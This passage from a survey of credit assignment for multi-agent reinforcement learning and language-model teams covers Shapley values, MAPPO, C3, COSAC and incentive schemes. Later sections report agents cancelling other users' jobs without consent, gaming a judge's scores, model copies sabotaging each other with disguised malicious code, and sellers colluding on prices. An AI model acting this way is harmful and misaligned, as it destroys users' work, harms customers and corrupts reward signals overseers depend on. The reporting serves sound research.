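The Shapley value isn't factored, although it looks fairer. If agent 3 left the fridge for another job worth 3, G would rise from 18 to 21 and the agent's difference reward would rise from 0 to 3, but its Shapley value would fall from 4 to 3. The half-shares in the target problems are also Shapley values, and they can keep agents crowded together in the same way.

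The exact calculation needs v for 2ⁿ groups, which is 8 for three agents, about a million for twenty and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. A faster method draws orders of arrival at random and averages what each agent adds. After 100 random orders in the fridge example, the standard error for agent 1 is about 0.57. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sampling can break the symmetry of the exact value. For example, agents 2 and 3 are interchangeable, but a sample containing only the order 1, 2, 3 gives one of them 12 and the other nothing.

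Even with sampling, the designer needs to know how teams that never ran would have scored. They have to get these values of v from a learned critic or from a system that can return to a saved state, as *CASI* (2026) does for language models that search for information.

*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) starts instead from the core, the set of divisions that give every group at least what it could earn alone. The fridge example has no such division. Agent 1 could earn the full 18 with either partner, so agents 2 and 3 would each have to receive nothing, but together they could earn 12 without agent 1.

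### Strong results from a shared reward

A much simpler method, MAPPO, called much of this work into question. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave every agent the team reward without trying to separate individual contributions. MAPPO extends PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. A central critic predicts the return from the whole situation, and the agents learn from how far the actual result was above or below that prediction. Zhao and Xie explain that MAPPO's baseline averages over every agent's actions, rather than one agent's as in COMA, so it doesn't distinguish between agents.

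| Test | MAPPO | Value decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5 marines against 6 | 89.1% wins | 75.8% (QMIX) |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 93.8% wins | 39.1% (QMIX) |
| StarCraft, 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3% wins | 9.4% (QMIX) |
| Football, 3 attackers against 1 defender | 88.0% success | 8.1% (QMIX) |
| Football, hard counterattack | 77.4% success | 3.2% (QMIX) |
| Hanabi, 2 players | 23.89 points | 23.83 (VDN) |
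| Hanabi, 5 players | 23.04 points | 21.28 (VDN) |

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with QMIX on 23 StarCraft maps, tuning both methods over equally large sets of options. One version of MAPPO had a median win rate at least as high as QMIX's on every map. A more elaborate method, RODE, clearly beat MAPPO on some hard maps when both had the same amount of training data. Agents whose critics used only local information did about as well as MAPPO in StarCraft, but they scored only 20.75 out of 25 in five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

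MAPPO and QMIX differ in their whole learning algorithm as well as in how they assign credit, so these results don't show that individual credit is useless. The teams were also small relative to the amount of training data. By the earlier calculation for a single choice, agents in a team of 27 need about 104 trials to tell a good action from a bad one using G alone. A battle involves many choices, but the StarCraft agents could train for up to ten million steps.

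### Where individual credit still helps

MAPPO has since become a standard method for comparison, and recent studies have tried to add individual credit to it or to similar methods. Zhao and Xie combined three baselines. The first averages over one agent's actions, the second over all agents' actions, and the third over the actions of the agents most closely linked to that agent at the time, which a neural network learns to identify. Zhao and Xie report better results than earlier methods on StarCraft, with larger gains on harder tasks in a newer, more random version.

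Moghaddasi's wildfire study offers the clearest comparison because it kept MAPPO fixed and changed only the reward. To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator replayed one step without that agent's firefighting action, under the same random events. Moghaddasi scored each run by how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower scores are better. The average score was 20.9% with difference rewards and 26.6% with the team reward. Difference rewards also beat a local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire, and they scored better than both alternatives in all eight paired runs. When ground crews had to carry their own water and could start firebreaks from burned ground, the gap between difference rewards and the team reward grew to about ten percentage points.

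Replacing MAPPO's usual signal with credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the team reward. The critic's credit was specific to each agent but inaccurate. In this simulator, then, individual credit helped when the designer could measure it by replay. The study covers only one environment with eight agents, and replay needs a simulator that can return to any moment.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) found that individual credit can also badly hurt a team's performance in the cooking game Overcooked. A counter separates two cooks, so one has to pass ingredients across for the other to put in the pot. Agents that earned rewards only for delivered soups never delivered any. The designers then added bonuses for useful steps, such as placing an ingredient in the pot. The average return was 65.6 when the cooks split each bonus equally,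 but only 0.4 when the whole bonus went to the cook who took the step. The cook passing the ingredients had no reason to continue, because the other cook always got the bonus for placing them.

The best reward in this kitchen was a mixture that gave 4.5 points to the cook at the pot and 1.5 to the supplier when the cook at the pot placed an ingredient. It reached an average return of 87.2. In a control test, Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 points to the cook at the pot. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the return fell to 0.4. This change would have made no difference to agents that learn from the team's total, which was still 6.

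## Rewards for teams of language models

In many teams of language models, one agent prepares what the next one uses, as the two cooks in Overcooked do. For example, a planner writes a plan, a solver reads it and writes an answer, and a checker may read both before the team responds. The designer still has to work out what each agent contributed, but some of the earlier methods don't suit these teams.

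When the agents are language models, an action is a whole message. COMA can compare a StarCraft unit's move with every other possible move, but nobody can list every plan a model might write, so the designer has to sample a few. Treating each token (a word or part of one) as an action would give fewer options at each step but much longer runs, and an agent often learns little from a reward for a single token. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore treat the complete response as one action in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They also note that central critics don't scale well to so many possible messages.

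The agents also often act in sequence. Replacing the planner's message while keeping the solver's answer makes little sense, because the solver wrote that answer after reading the plan. A run usually yields only one score at the end, such as whether the answer was right. In some systems, an agent called an orchestrator decides during the run which agents to give work to, so two runs on the same task may involve different teams.

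### One score for the whole team

A common way to train a single language model is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It needs no critic. Liu and colleagues extend this to teams and call the result MAGRPO. The team attempts each task G times, and every agent learns from the same number for run g:

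Â(g) = R(g) − [R(1) + … + R(G)] / G

where R(g) is the total reward of that run. This is the team reward with the group's average subtracted. Each agent has its own model and works from its own prompt, but all of them receive the same credit.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters each to summarise Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. The trained pair reached 94.5% on the team's reward scale, compared with 23.2% for an untrained pair working in the same way. The reward measured only the lengths of the summaries, how much vocabulary they shared and how many transition words they used. The agents clearly learned to coordinate length and style, but the score doesn't show whether the summaries also became more accurate.

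### A planner and a solver

Suppose a planner writes a good plan half the time. The solver succeeds with probability 0.9 after a good plan and 0.3 after a bad one, so the team succeeds in 60% of runs. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the shared score minus its average is +0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure.

Sequential credit instead rewards each agent by how much its own message changed the chance of success. If the chance starts at 0.6 and a good plan raises it to 0.9, the planner receives +0.3. If the solver then succeeds, the chance rises to 1 and the solver receives +0.1.

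| Plan | Result | Share of runs | Shared score, both agents | Sequential credit, planner | Sequential credit, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Success | 45% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Good | Failure | 5% | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Bad | Success | 15% | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Bad | Failure | 35% | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A quarter of all successes follow a bad plan, and the shared score then reinforces that plan by +0.4. These errors average out over many runs, so a good plan receives +0.3 on average under either scheme and a bad one receives −0.3. But the shared score is noisier. Its variance is 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from the plan and 0.15 from the solver's luck. Each further agent in the chain can add more noise.

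The solver receives +0.7 for solving a problem after a bad plan and +0.1 for solving one after a good plan. This difference creates no incentive to favor bad plans, because the solver's credit averages zero after either kind. The solver can raise that average only by solving more problems than before.

GRPO has a related difficulty with the solver because it was designed to compare answers to the same prompt, and the solver's prompt includes the plan, which differs from run to run. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that ordinary GRPO ignores these differences when it compares runs. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) avoids the problem with AT-GRPO, which groups responses by agent and by turn. The paper reports accuracies of 96.0–99.5% on planning tasks, compared with 14–47% for the single-agent baseline, and smaller gains in coding and mathematics. AT-GRPO scores each candidate message immediately and continues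 only from the best, so it needs a way to judge a plan before the solver has carried it out.

### Rerunning the team from one message

In the example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 are given. In a real team the designer has to estimate them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this by rerunning the later part of the work, much as the air traffic study reran its simulator. Their method, C3, has four steps:

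1. The team completes a run, and the system records everything that each agent read and wrote.
2. The system returns to one message and has the same agent write several alternatives from the same context.
3. After each alternative, the later agents finish the task one or more times, and the system averages their final scores.
4. Each alternative's credit is its own average minus the average for the other alternatives.

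Suppose the planner writes one good plan and one bad one. With enough reruns, their averages approach 0.9 and 0.3, so their credits approach +0.6 and −0.6. If both plans are good, both credits approach zero. The other plan is good half the time, so a good plan's credit averages +0.3, the same as its sequential credit.

When Chen and colleagues trained a pair this way, they sampled two plans for each problem and four solutions to each plan. This yields eight final scores from ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would take sixteen. The solver's credit comes from comparing the four solutions to the same plan.

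The reruns are valid only if the written record, or trace, contains everything that affects what happens next. The system has to log what tools returned, what was in the agents' memory and which agent was told to act. If one component is random, the system can resample it, which adds noise. But if the first run changed a database and the record doesn't let the system undo the change, the second run starts from a different state. Zhang makes the same point about web pages and other outside systems, since having a model reread an old transcript doesn't restore them. C3 is therefore exact only in the sense that, if the record is complete, the remaining error is sampling noise.

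Chen and colleagues tested how well C3 ranks alternative messages in a team of two 4-billion-parameter models. At each of 100 decision points, they continued four alternatives sixteen times each to get a reference ranking. C3, using four continuations of its own, had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it still scored below C3 when given four times as much data. A second set of sixteen continuations correlated at only 0.73 with the first, so C3 was close to the best score the test allowed. However, the critic was a small text encoder, and a larger one might do better.

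They then trained the pair on mathematics problems with three kinds of credit and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Credit | Accuracy, 512 tokens per message | Accuracy, 2,048 tokens per message | Training tokens at the longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 88.5% | 0 |
| MAPPO (central critic) | 69.3% | 88.9% | 191.9 million |
| MAGRPO (shared score) | 74.5% | 89.0% | 213.6 million |
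| C3 (reruns) | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120.0 million |

At the shorter limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points over five training runs each. On the other three benchmarks, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. At the longer limit, the untrained pair scored higher than any trained pair did at the shorter one, so much of the 8-point gain may come from learning to fit an answer into 512 tokens. The longer runs give a different reason to prefer C3, which is that the MAGRPO team, trained on a shared score, eventually broke down and finished at 1.9%. The MAGRPO figure in the table is from step 250, before the breakdown.

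### Why long chains are harder

With n alternatives and c reruns of each, the noise in one C3 credit has variance σ²n/[c(n − 1)], where σ² is the variance of the final score after a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula. But in a long chain, the choice of an early message may hardly affect the final score, leaving little difference for the reruns to detect.

Chen and colleagues measured this on the opening message of six workflows. They continued each of four alternative messages four times, split the continuations into two halves, and checked whether the alternatives ranked similarly in both.

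| Team | Messages per run | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Variance of the noise | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
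| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, so one restatement is about as good as another. Ranking the restatements as reliably as the alternatives in the two-agent chain would take roughly 200 continuations per restatement instead of four, and that effort would be wasted on a message that matters so little. A designer with limited compute would do better to find the messages whose alternatives lead to different results and use the continuations there.

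### Crediting an agent by deleting it

A comparison that takes less compute is to leave the agent out altogether. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, which is a difference reward with absence as the default. The Thinker receives no credit for the team's success if the Solver would have succeeded anyway.

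The same treatment doesn't work for the Solver, because the team has no final answer without the Solver. Li and colleagues instead reward the Solver with a mixture of the team's score and the score the Solver gets when working alone.

Deletion measures something slightly different from C3. Suppose the solver in the example succeeds 80% of the time with no plan. A good plan then receives 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1 on average and a bad one 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, instead of +0.3 and −0.3. Both credits are 0.2 lower. Chen and colleagues call this shift a bias and prove that more runs don't remove it, because a solver with no plan is in a situation that the planner's real alternatives never create.

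The bias is the same for every plan the planner might have written at that point, so it doesn't change how the plans rank, and it cancels from the average training update for the same reason that COMA's baseline does. Li and colleagues prove this for cases in which the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The bias does matter when a designer compares credit between agents, for example to decide which one to drop. Over 150 decision points in a three-agent team, Chen and colleagues found that the bias averaged about 0.16 in absolute value on a scale from 0 to 1, although part of that is sampling error.

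CCPO's gains are small and uneven. With GRPO as the learning algorithm, it beat the shared score on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a set of only 40 contest problems, it gained 10 points or more with three models and lost 12.5 with the fourth. With a different learning algorithm and a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% for the shared score. CCPO also needed extra calls to the program that checks answers, so the methods compared didn't use equal amounts of computing.

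### Modelling the score instead of rerunning

Each rerun in C3 needs another final score. Scoring takes little effort when a program checks the answer, but much more when a person has to judge it or a robot has to carry out the plan. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra scores by fitting a model to those already collected.

Their target is a version of the aristocrat utility for agents that act in order. The original redraws one agent's action and holds all its teammates' actions fixed. The sequential aristocrat utility holds only the earlier messages fixed and lets the later agents respond to the new one. It subtracts from the team's score R the score expected before agent k acted. Averaged over what the later agents might do, this gives

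Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

which is the credit in the planner and solver example. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, among all terms that depend only on the earlier messages, subtracting this one leaves the smallest expected squared credit. COSAC estimates it as follows:

1. The team makes a batch of runs, each with its usual score.
2. A ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit that keeps the coefficients small, splits the score into one term per agent: R ≈ φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K).
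3. For each agent, the current models write continuations from its actual message, and others from a fresh draw of that message. Nobody scores these.
4. The regression predicts a score for every continuation. The agent's credit is the average prediction after its actual message minus the average after the redrawn ones.

A regression can't have a separate coefficient for every possible message, so Deshmukh and colleagues first sorted the messages into groups. For multiple-choice questions, they grouped messages by the answer chosen. For code, they used a small text encoder to group messages with similar content.

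In the planner and solver example, suppose the regression sorts the solver's messages into right and wrong answers. The solver's term is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the planner's term is zero because the plan affects the score only through the answer. The planner still receives a credit of +0.3 for a good plan, because the plan raises the share of right answers in the simulated continuations from 0.6 to 0.9. The solver's credit for a right answer after that plan is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1.

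COSAC's weak point, like VDN's, is its reliance on a sum of separate terms. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a game that such a sum can't describe, in which two agents each pick one of four numbers and the team wins if both numbers are odd or both are even. COSAC learned more slowly there than MAGRPO, with an average regret (the shortfall from the best reward during training) of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of choices reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084. But the number of these terms grows quickly with the size of the team, and fitting more terms takes more runs.

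### What COSAC's results measure

The largest improvement was in a simulated team with no language models. Each agent picked one of four actions after seeing the earlier picks, and Deshmukh and colleagues could calculate the exact credit. With 16 agents and a reward that really was a sum, COSAC's mean squared error was one-thirtieth of MAGRPO's and about half of C3's. The improvement in learning was smaller. With ten agents, COSAC's regret was 0.102 and MAGRPO's was 0.125, averaged over rewards with and without interactions. With two agents, MAGRPO did slightly better.

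The researchers also trained two teams of four language models. In the first team, the models had 0.6 billion parameters each, answered ten science questions and earned the reward by agreeing on the right answer. COSAC's training regret was 17% lower than that of MAGRPO, the best rival method without a critic. In the second team, models with 1.7 billion parameters planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short Python programs, and COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MAGRPO's.

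One of the ten programming tasks accounts for 81% of the gain in average reward. Without that task, the reduction in regret is 24%. COSAC did better than MAGRPO on four of the ten tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. In 22 of the 30 paired runs, both methods ended with the same final reward. Regret here measures the reward a team missed while practising on these tasks, so the experiment shows faster learning on some of them. It doesn't test whether COSAC's teams write better programs on new tasks.

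### Choosing between reruns and a model

| Method | How it values a message | Extra final scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | Score of the whole run | None | Noise from teammates |
| CCPO | Comparison with a run without the agent | One per comparison | Shifted credit, and some agents can't be left out |
| C3 | Reruns of the later agents | One per rerun | Needs a complete record |
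| COSAC | Regression and simulated continuations | None | Misses interactions that the regression leaves out |

Deshmukh and colleagues calculate that C3 needs N × K × L extra scores for N runs, K agents and L reruns of each. With the settings of their programming experiment (12 runs, four agents, four continuations), that would be 192 extra tests of a program for every 12 ordinary ones. In their simulations, every method had the same total number of scores, so C3 could make fewer updates, and it had the highest regret of the four methods tested. In the two-agent training by Chen and colleagues, however, C3 used eight scores per problem, the same as the other methods, because each rerun was used for both agents. The number of extra scores C3 needs therefore depends heavily on how far the designer can share reruns between agents.

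COSAC still requires the models to write the simulated continuations, and if these include calls to real tools, the designer has to run the tools or imitate their output. If a program can easily score the result and the record is complete, C3 is safer because it assumes nothing about how the agents' contributions combine. If scores are hard to obtain, a regression makes better use of the few available. The designer can then rerun a small sample of messages to check the credit that the regression assigns.

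### AI judges and credit functions written by a model

A language model can also read the run and score each step. Li, Ren and Yan (2026) call this model a coach in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*. The coach receives the agent's role, input, action and any tool output, and scores the action from 0 to 10. If an agent reports that a file is missing, the coach can give the low score to the earlier agent that should have saved it. This method, called MAPPA, gives the agents something to learn from even when every run fails.

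After training with a coach, teams of three small models improved by 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points on 30 problems from one math contest and by 7.8 to 17.2 points on 32 problems from an easier one. Li and colleagues compared the trained teams with the same teams before training, and they report results from the checkpoint that scored best on those same problems. The gains therefore show that training with a coach can help, but not that it works better than training with a shared score.

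In Li and colleagues' data analysis experiment, three agents prepared data, built a model and made predictions. On six new tasks, their success rate at predicting categories rose from 43.8% to 56.2%, then fell back to 43.8% with further training, while their success rate at predicting numbers stayed at its peak of 87.5%. The coach had scored numerical tasks 0.5 to 1.8 points higher throughout, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this. The training method compared actions across the whole batch, so mediocre work on a numerical task could look better than good work on a category task. Comparing only attempts at the same task would have cancelled this bias.

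Scoring every step also gives agents more to exploit than a single final score does. Zhang lists agents that pad their messages when a judge scores the messages, and agents that make useless tool calls when tool calls earn a reward. If the coach also scores an agent's written reasoning, the agent may learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. One safeguard is to let the judge adjust the final score only slightly. Li and colleagues, who developed CCPO, also tested a method called SEPO, in which the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings can change an agent's reward by less than 0.2. This keeps the ratings from outweighing the result but limits what they can add. On MATH500, SEPO scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than training with the shared score.

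A language model judge can also divide credit among agents that aren't language models. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, LLM-MCA gives a fixed language model a description of the environment, along with the observations, actions and team rewards from an episode. The model returns a number for each agent at each step. The agents need the model only during training.

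QLLM uses a language model to write a Python function that computes each agent's credit. This is similar to having a model write reward programs and revise them between training rounds. According to Zhang, the function works on every run with almost no further compute. A designer can read and test the function, which is harder to do with a judge's individual scores. But a mistake in the function affects every run in the same way, so averaging over more runs won't remove it.

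### Lazy agents

Under a shared score, an agent that contributes nothing still receives full credit when the team succeeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this problem in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the work, another does the reasoning, and the two take turns. After training with a shared score, the reasoning agent often left its message blank or just summarised what the planning agent had written.

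To measure this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training, the effect of the reasoning agent's messages fell almost to zero, while the effect of the planning agent's messages grew. The two agents' accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4% during training. Across seven mathematics benchmarks they averaged 52.0%, which was worse than the 55.1% averaged by a single model of the same size trained alone.

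Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the learning algorithm, which divides each run's update by the number of turns so that long runs don't dominate. If a successful run earns +0.4, each turn counts for 0.2 in a run of two turns but only 0.05 in a run of eight. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so their turns received stronger reinforcement. Zhang and colleagues argue that short runs also get a lighter penalty when they fail. But dividing by the number of turns makes the penalty on each turn of a short run larger, so the explanation works only for successful runs.

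Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy from 74.4% to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less effect than before training. Zhang and colleagues then changed the training itself:

- They stopped dividing by the number of turns.
- They added a reward for messages that affect the next message, averaged over similar messages from different runs.
- They let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It earned +1 if hiding that work made a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

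The average over the seven benchmarks rose to 58.4% with 7-billion-parameter models. With 14-billion-parameter models, it was 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for the single trained model. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the 7-billion-parameter team's accuracy on all four benchmarks tested.

The reward for influence isn't factored, because a misleading message can affect the next agent as much as a helpful one. It depends on the final score to discourage misleading messages. CCPO's credit is closer to what the designer wants, because the Thinker earns a positive reward only if the team does better than the Solver would have done alone. But a Thinker that writes nothing earns zero, like the sensors that stayed off, and one that tries and does harm earns less, so removing the reward for idleness may not be enough to get a weak agent to start contributing. SHARP, another method aimed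 at free-riding, adds an estimate of each agent's Shapley value to the team's score. According to Zhang, its reported average gain over other multi-agent methods is 14.1%.

### When an agent decides who acts

Credit is harder to define when an orchestrator chooses which agents to call, because the agents it didn't call never acted. COSAC assumes a fixed order of agents. C3 can treat the orchestrator's choice as another message, replace it and rerun what follows, but the reruns take a lot of compute if each choice starts dozens of agents.

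M-GRPO is a version of GRPO for a main agent with several sub-agents. As Zhang describes it, the method first compares results across different team compositions to estimate what each agent contributed, then compares each agent's own attempts with one another. This lets the designer train each agent separately.

For its Agent Swarm, Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator directly. Zhang gives the formula as

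r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish

The first term scores the result of the task, the second rewards speed gained by working in parallel, and the third rewards sub-agents that finish their work. An orchestrator that has never split up a task can't learn that doing so helps, so the second term encourages it to split tasks. On its own, that term would reward starting sub-agents that do nothing useful, which the third term discourages. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the result of the task counted. Zhang notes that the company hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training or check what each term contributed.

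The published experiments on credit are far smaller than this system, which has run with up to 300 sub-agents.

| Method | Parameters per model | Agents in the trained team | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | 1.7 billion | 2 | Summaries and introductions to papers |
| CCPO | 1.5 to 8 billion | 2 | Mathematics |
| C3 | 4 billion | 2 or 3 | Mathematics |
| COSAC | 0.6 or 1.7 billion | 4 | Ten science questions, ten programming tasks |
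| MAPPA | 1.5 or 4 billion | 3 | Mathematics, data analysis |
| Changes to ReMA | 3 to 14 billion | 2 roles sharing one model | Mathematics |

Most academic teams in Zhang's survey complete a run in 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports runs of thousands of steps. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no open academic method trained on runs that long, and none that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

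## Agents that keep objectives of their own

In the teams described so far, the designer could choose each agent's entire reward. That isn't possible when the agents work for different people. Someone who runs a shared computing cluster can't change what a visitor's agent is trying to achieve, but can add something to it, such as a fee, a bonus or a rule. If uᵢ is what the outcome is worth to agent i's user and tᵢ is what the designer adds, the agent pursues

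rᵢ = uᵢ + tᵢ

and G is usually the sum of the uᵢ.

### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what happens when the designer adds nothing. They built 77 scenarios in four environments where the users' requests compete:

- **Token budget:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers each want a fix added to shared code before a deadline, but there are only one or two machines to test the fixes on.
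- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so each booking displaces a routine patient, who then needs a new appointment.
- **Group order:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

In each scenario, the experiments compared a coordinator (one model that receives every user's request) with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. The agents were existing models, used without further training. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic row is the percentage of cases in which both patients got appointments.

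| Environment | Coordinator | One agent per user | Team with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | 97, 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3, 74.2 | 70.5, 65.3 | 95.3, 91.8 |

In the group orders, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

With the token budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent can raise G by destroying another user's work.

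The best fix for the token budget was to add a lead agent that had no jobs of its own, directed the others, and had instructions to rank jobs by value. Even a lead that could only give advice improved the score at every team size, so the agents were willing to give way when another agent told them which jobs mattered most. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one.

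The clinic needed a different fix because agents often put an urgent patient on a waiting list or booked a later day rather than displace a routine patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Poor communication was therefore not the main problem, and Opus 5 teams did better when they couldn't send messages. Paliskara and colleagues fixed most of the problem by instructing agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call.

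In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had received the special request in 94–99% of runs but had read it in only 47–67%. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for running them again. Letting only a lead place the order fixed 47.4%, hardly more than a rerun.

The coordinator differs from the team in two ways, since it has a single objective and also sees every request. An unread message would do the same damage in a team whose agents all wanted to maximise G, and no payment would fix it. These losses therefore don't measure how much harm separate objectives do on their own.

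### Incompatible tasks and price fixing

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a sharper conflict between three copies of the same model. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, agents sabotaged one another over four hours. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

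Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Mythos-class models also often locked out the other agents before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability didn't prevent the initial attack.

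In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board.

Price fixing harms customers but benefits the sellers as a group. If G counts only the sellers' profits, these agents served it very well. The remedies below aim to raise the total value to the participating agents, so the designer first has to decide whose values to include.

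### Paying agents for the value they create for others

In 1973, the economist Theodore Groves published a payment scheme that makes an agent with its own objective act as if it had G:

1. Each agent reports v̂ᵢ(x), the value it puts on each possible outcome x.
2. The designer picks the outcome x* with the highest total of reported values.
3. Agent i receives the total that the others reported for x*, minus a number hᵢ that doesn't depend on its own report.

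Adding the agent's true value vᵢ(x*) gives

rᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂ⱼ(x*) − hᵢ

The agent's report affects this sum only by changing which outcome the designer picks. If the agent reports its true values, the designer picks the outcome that maximizes the sum. The agent therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

Suppose three agents want the only overnight slot on a cluster and value it at 10, 7 and 4. A common choice for hᵢ is the highest total value the others could have had without agent i. For the winner, hᵢ is 7, because the second agent would have taken the slot. The others get nothing from the actual outcome, so the winner pays the full 7 and gains 3, which equals G with the agent (10) minus G without it (7).

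The result is a difference reward, except that the designer chooses again for the remaining agents and gives the slot to one of them instead of leaving it empty.

The winner's payment of 7 has to leave the group, because refunding it equally to the three agents would give the second agent a reason to report 9 instead of 7. The winner would then pay 9, and the second agent's refund would rise from 2.33 to 3.

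### When a team has to divide what it produces

The economist Bengt Holmström found a related limit in 1982. In his model, each agent chooses how much effort to put in, nobody else can observe that effort, and the agents must divide exactly what they jointly produce.

Suppose two agents produce an output x = a₁ + a₂, where aᵢ is agent i's effort and costs that agent aᵢ²/2. The surplus, which is output minus total cost, is largest when each agent's effort is 1, giving 2 − 1 = 1. But if the agents split the output equally, each gets only half of any output it adds, so each chooses an effort of 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75. With ten agents and equal shares, each chooses an effort of 0.1, and the surplus is 0.95 instead of 5.

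Other ways of dividing the output don't solve the problem when effort can vary smoothly. An agent chooses the effort that is best for the group only if it receives the full value of the last unit of output it adds. If that holds for all n agents, one more unit of output raises their total reward by n units, but there is only one more unit to divide.

The team can avoid this problem if someone outside it takes any leftover output. In the two-agent example, suppose each agent receives x − 1. When both make the best effort, x is 2 and each receives 1, which uses up the output exactly. If one makes less effort and x falls to 1.5, each receives 0.5 and the remaining 0.5 must go to the outsider. Each agent therefore loses the full value of any output it fails to produce.

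Holmström's theorem limits rewards of money or compute because someone has to supply them. A training signal is just a number used by a learning algorithm, so the designer can give it to as many agents as needed. In the sixty-agent bar example, each agent receives a team reward of 6.62 in the best arrangement, and nobody has to fund the total of about 397.

A platform that hosts other people's agents usually doesn't train them, so it has to offer something the agents' users want, such as money, tokens or a better place in the queue, and the theorem then applies. A company that trains the agents before users get them doesn't face the theorem's limit. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

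### Sharing part of each reward

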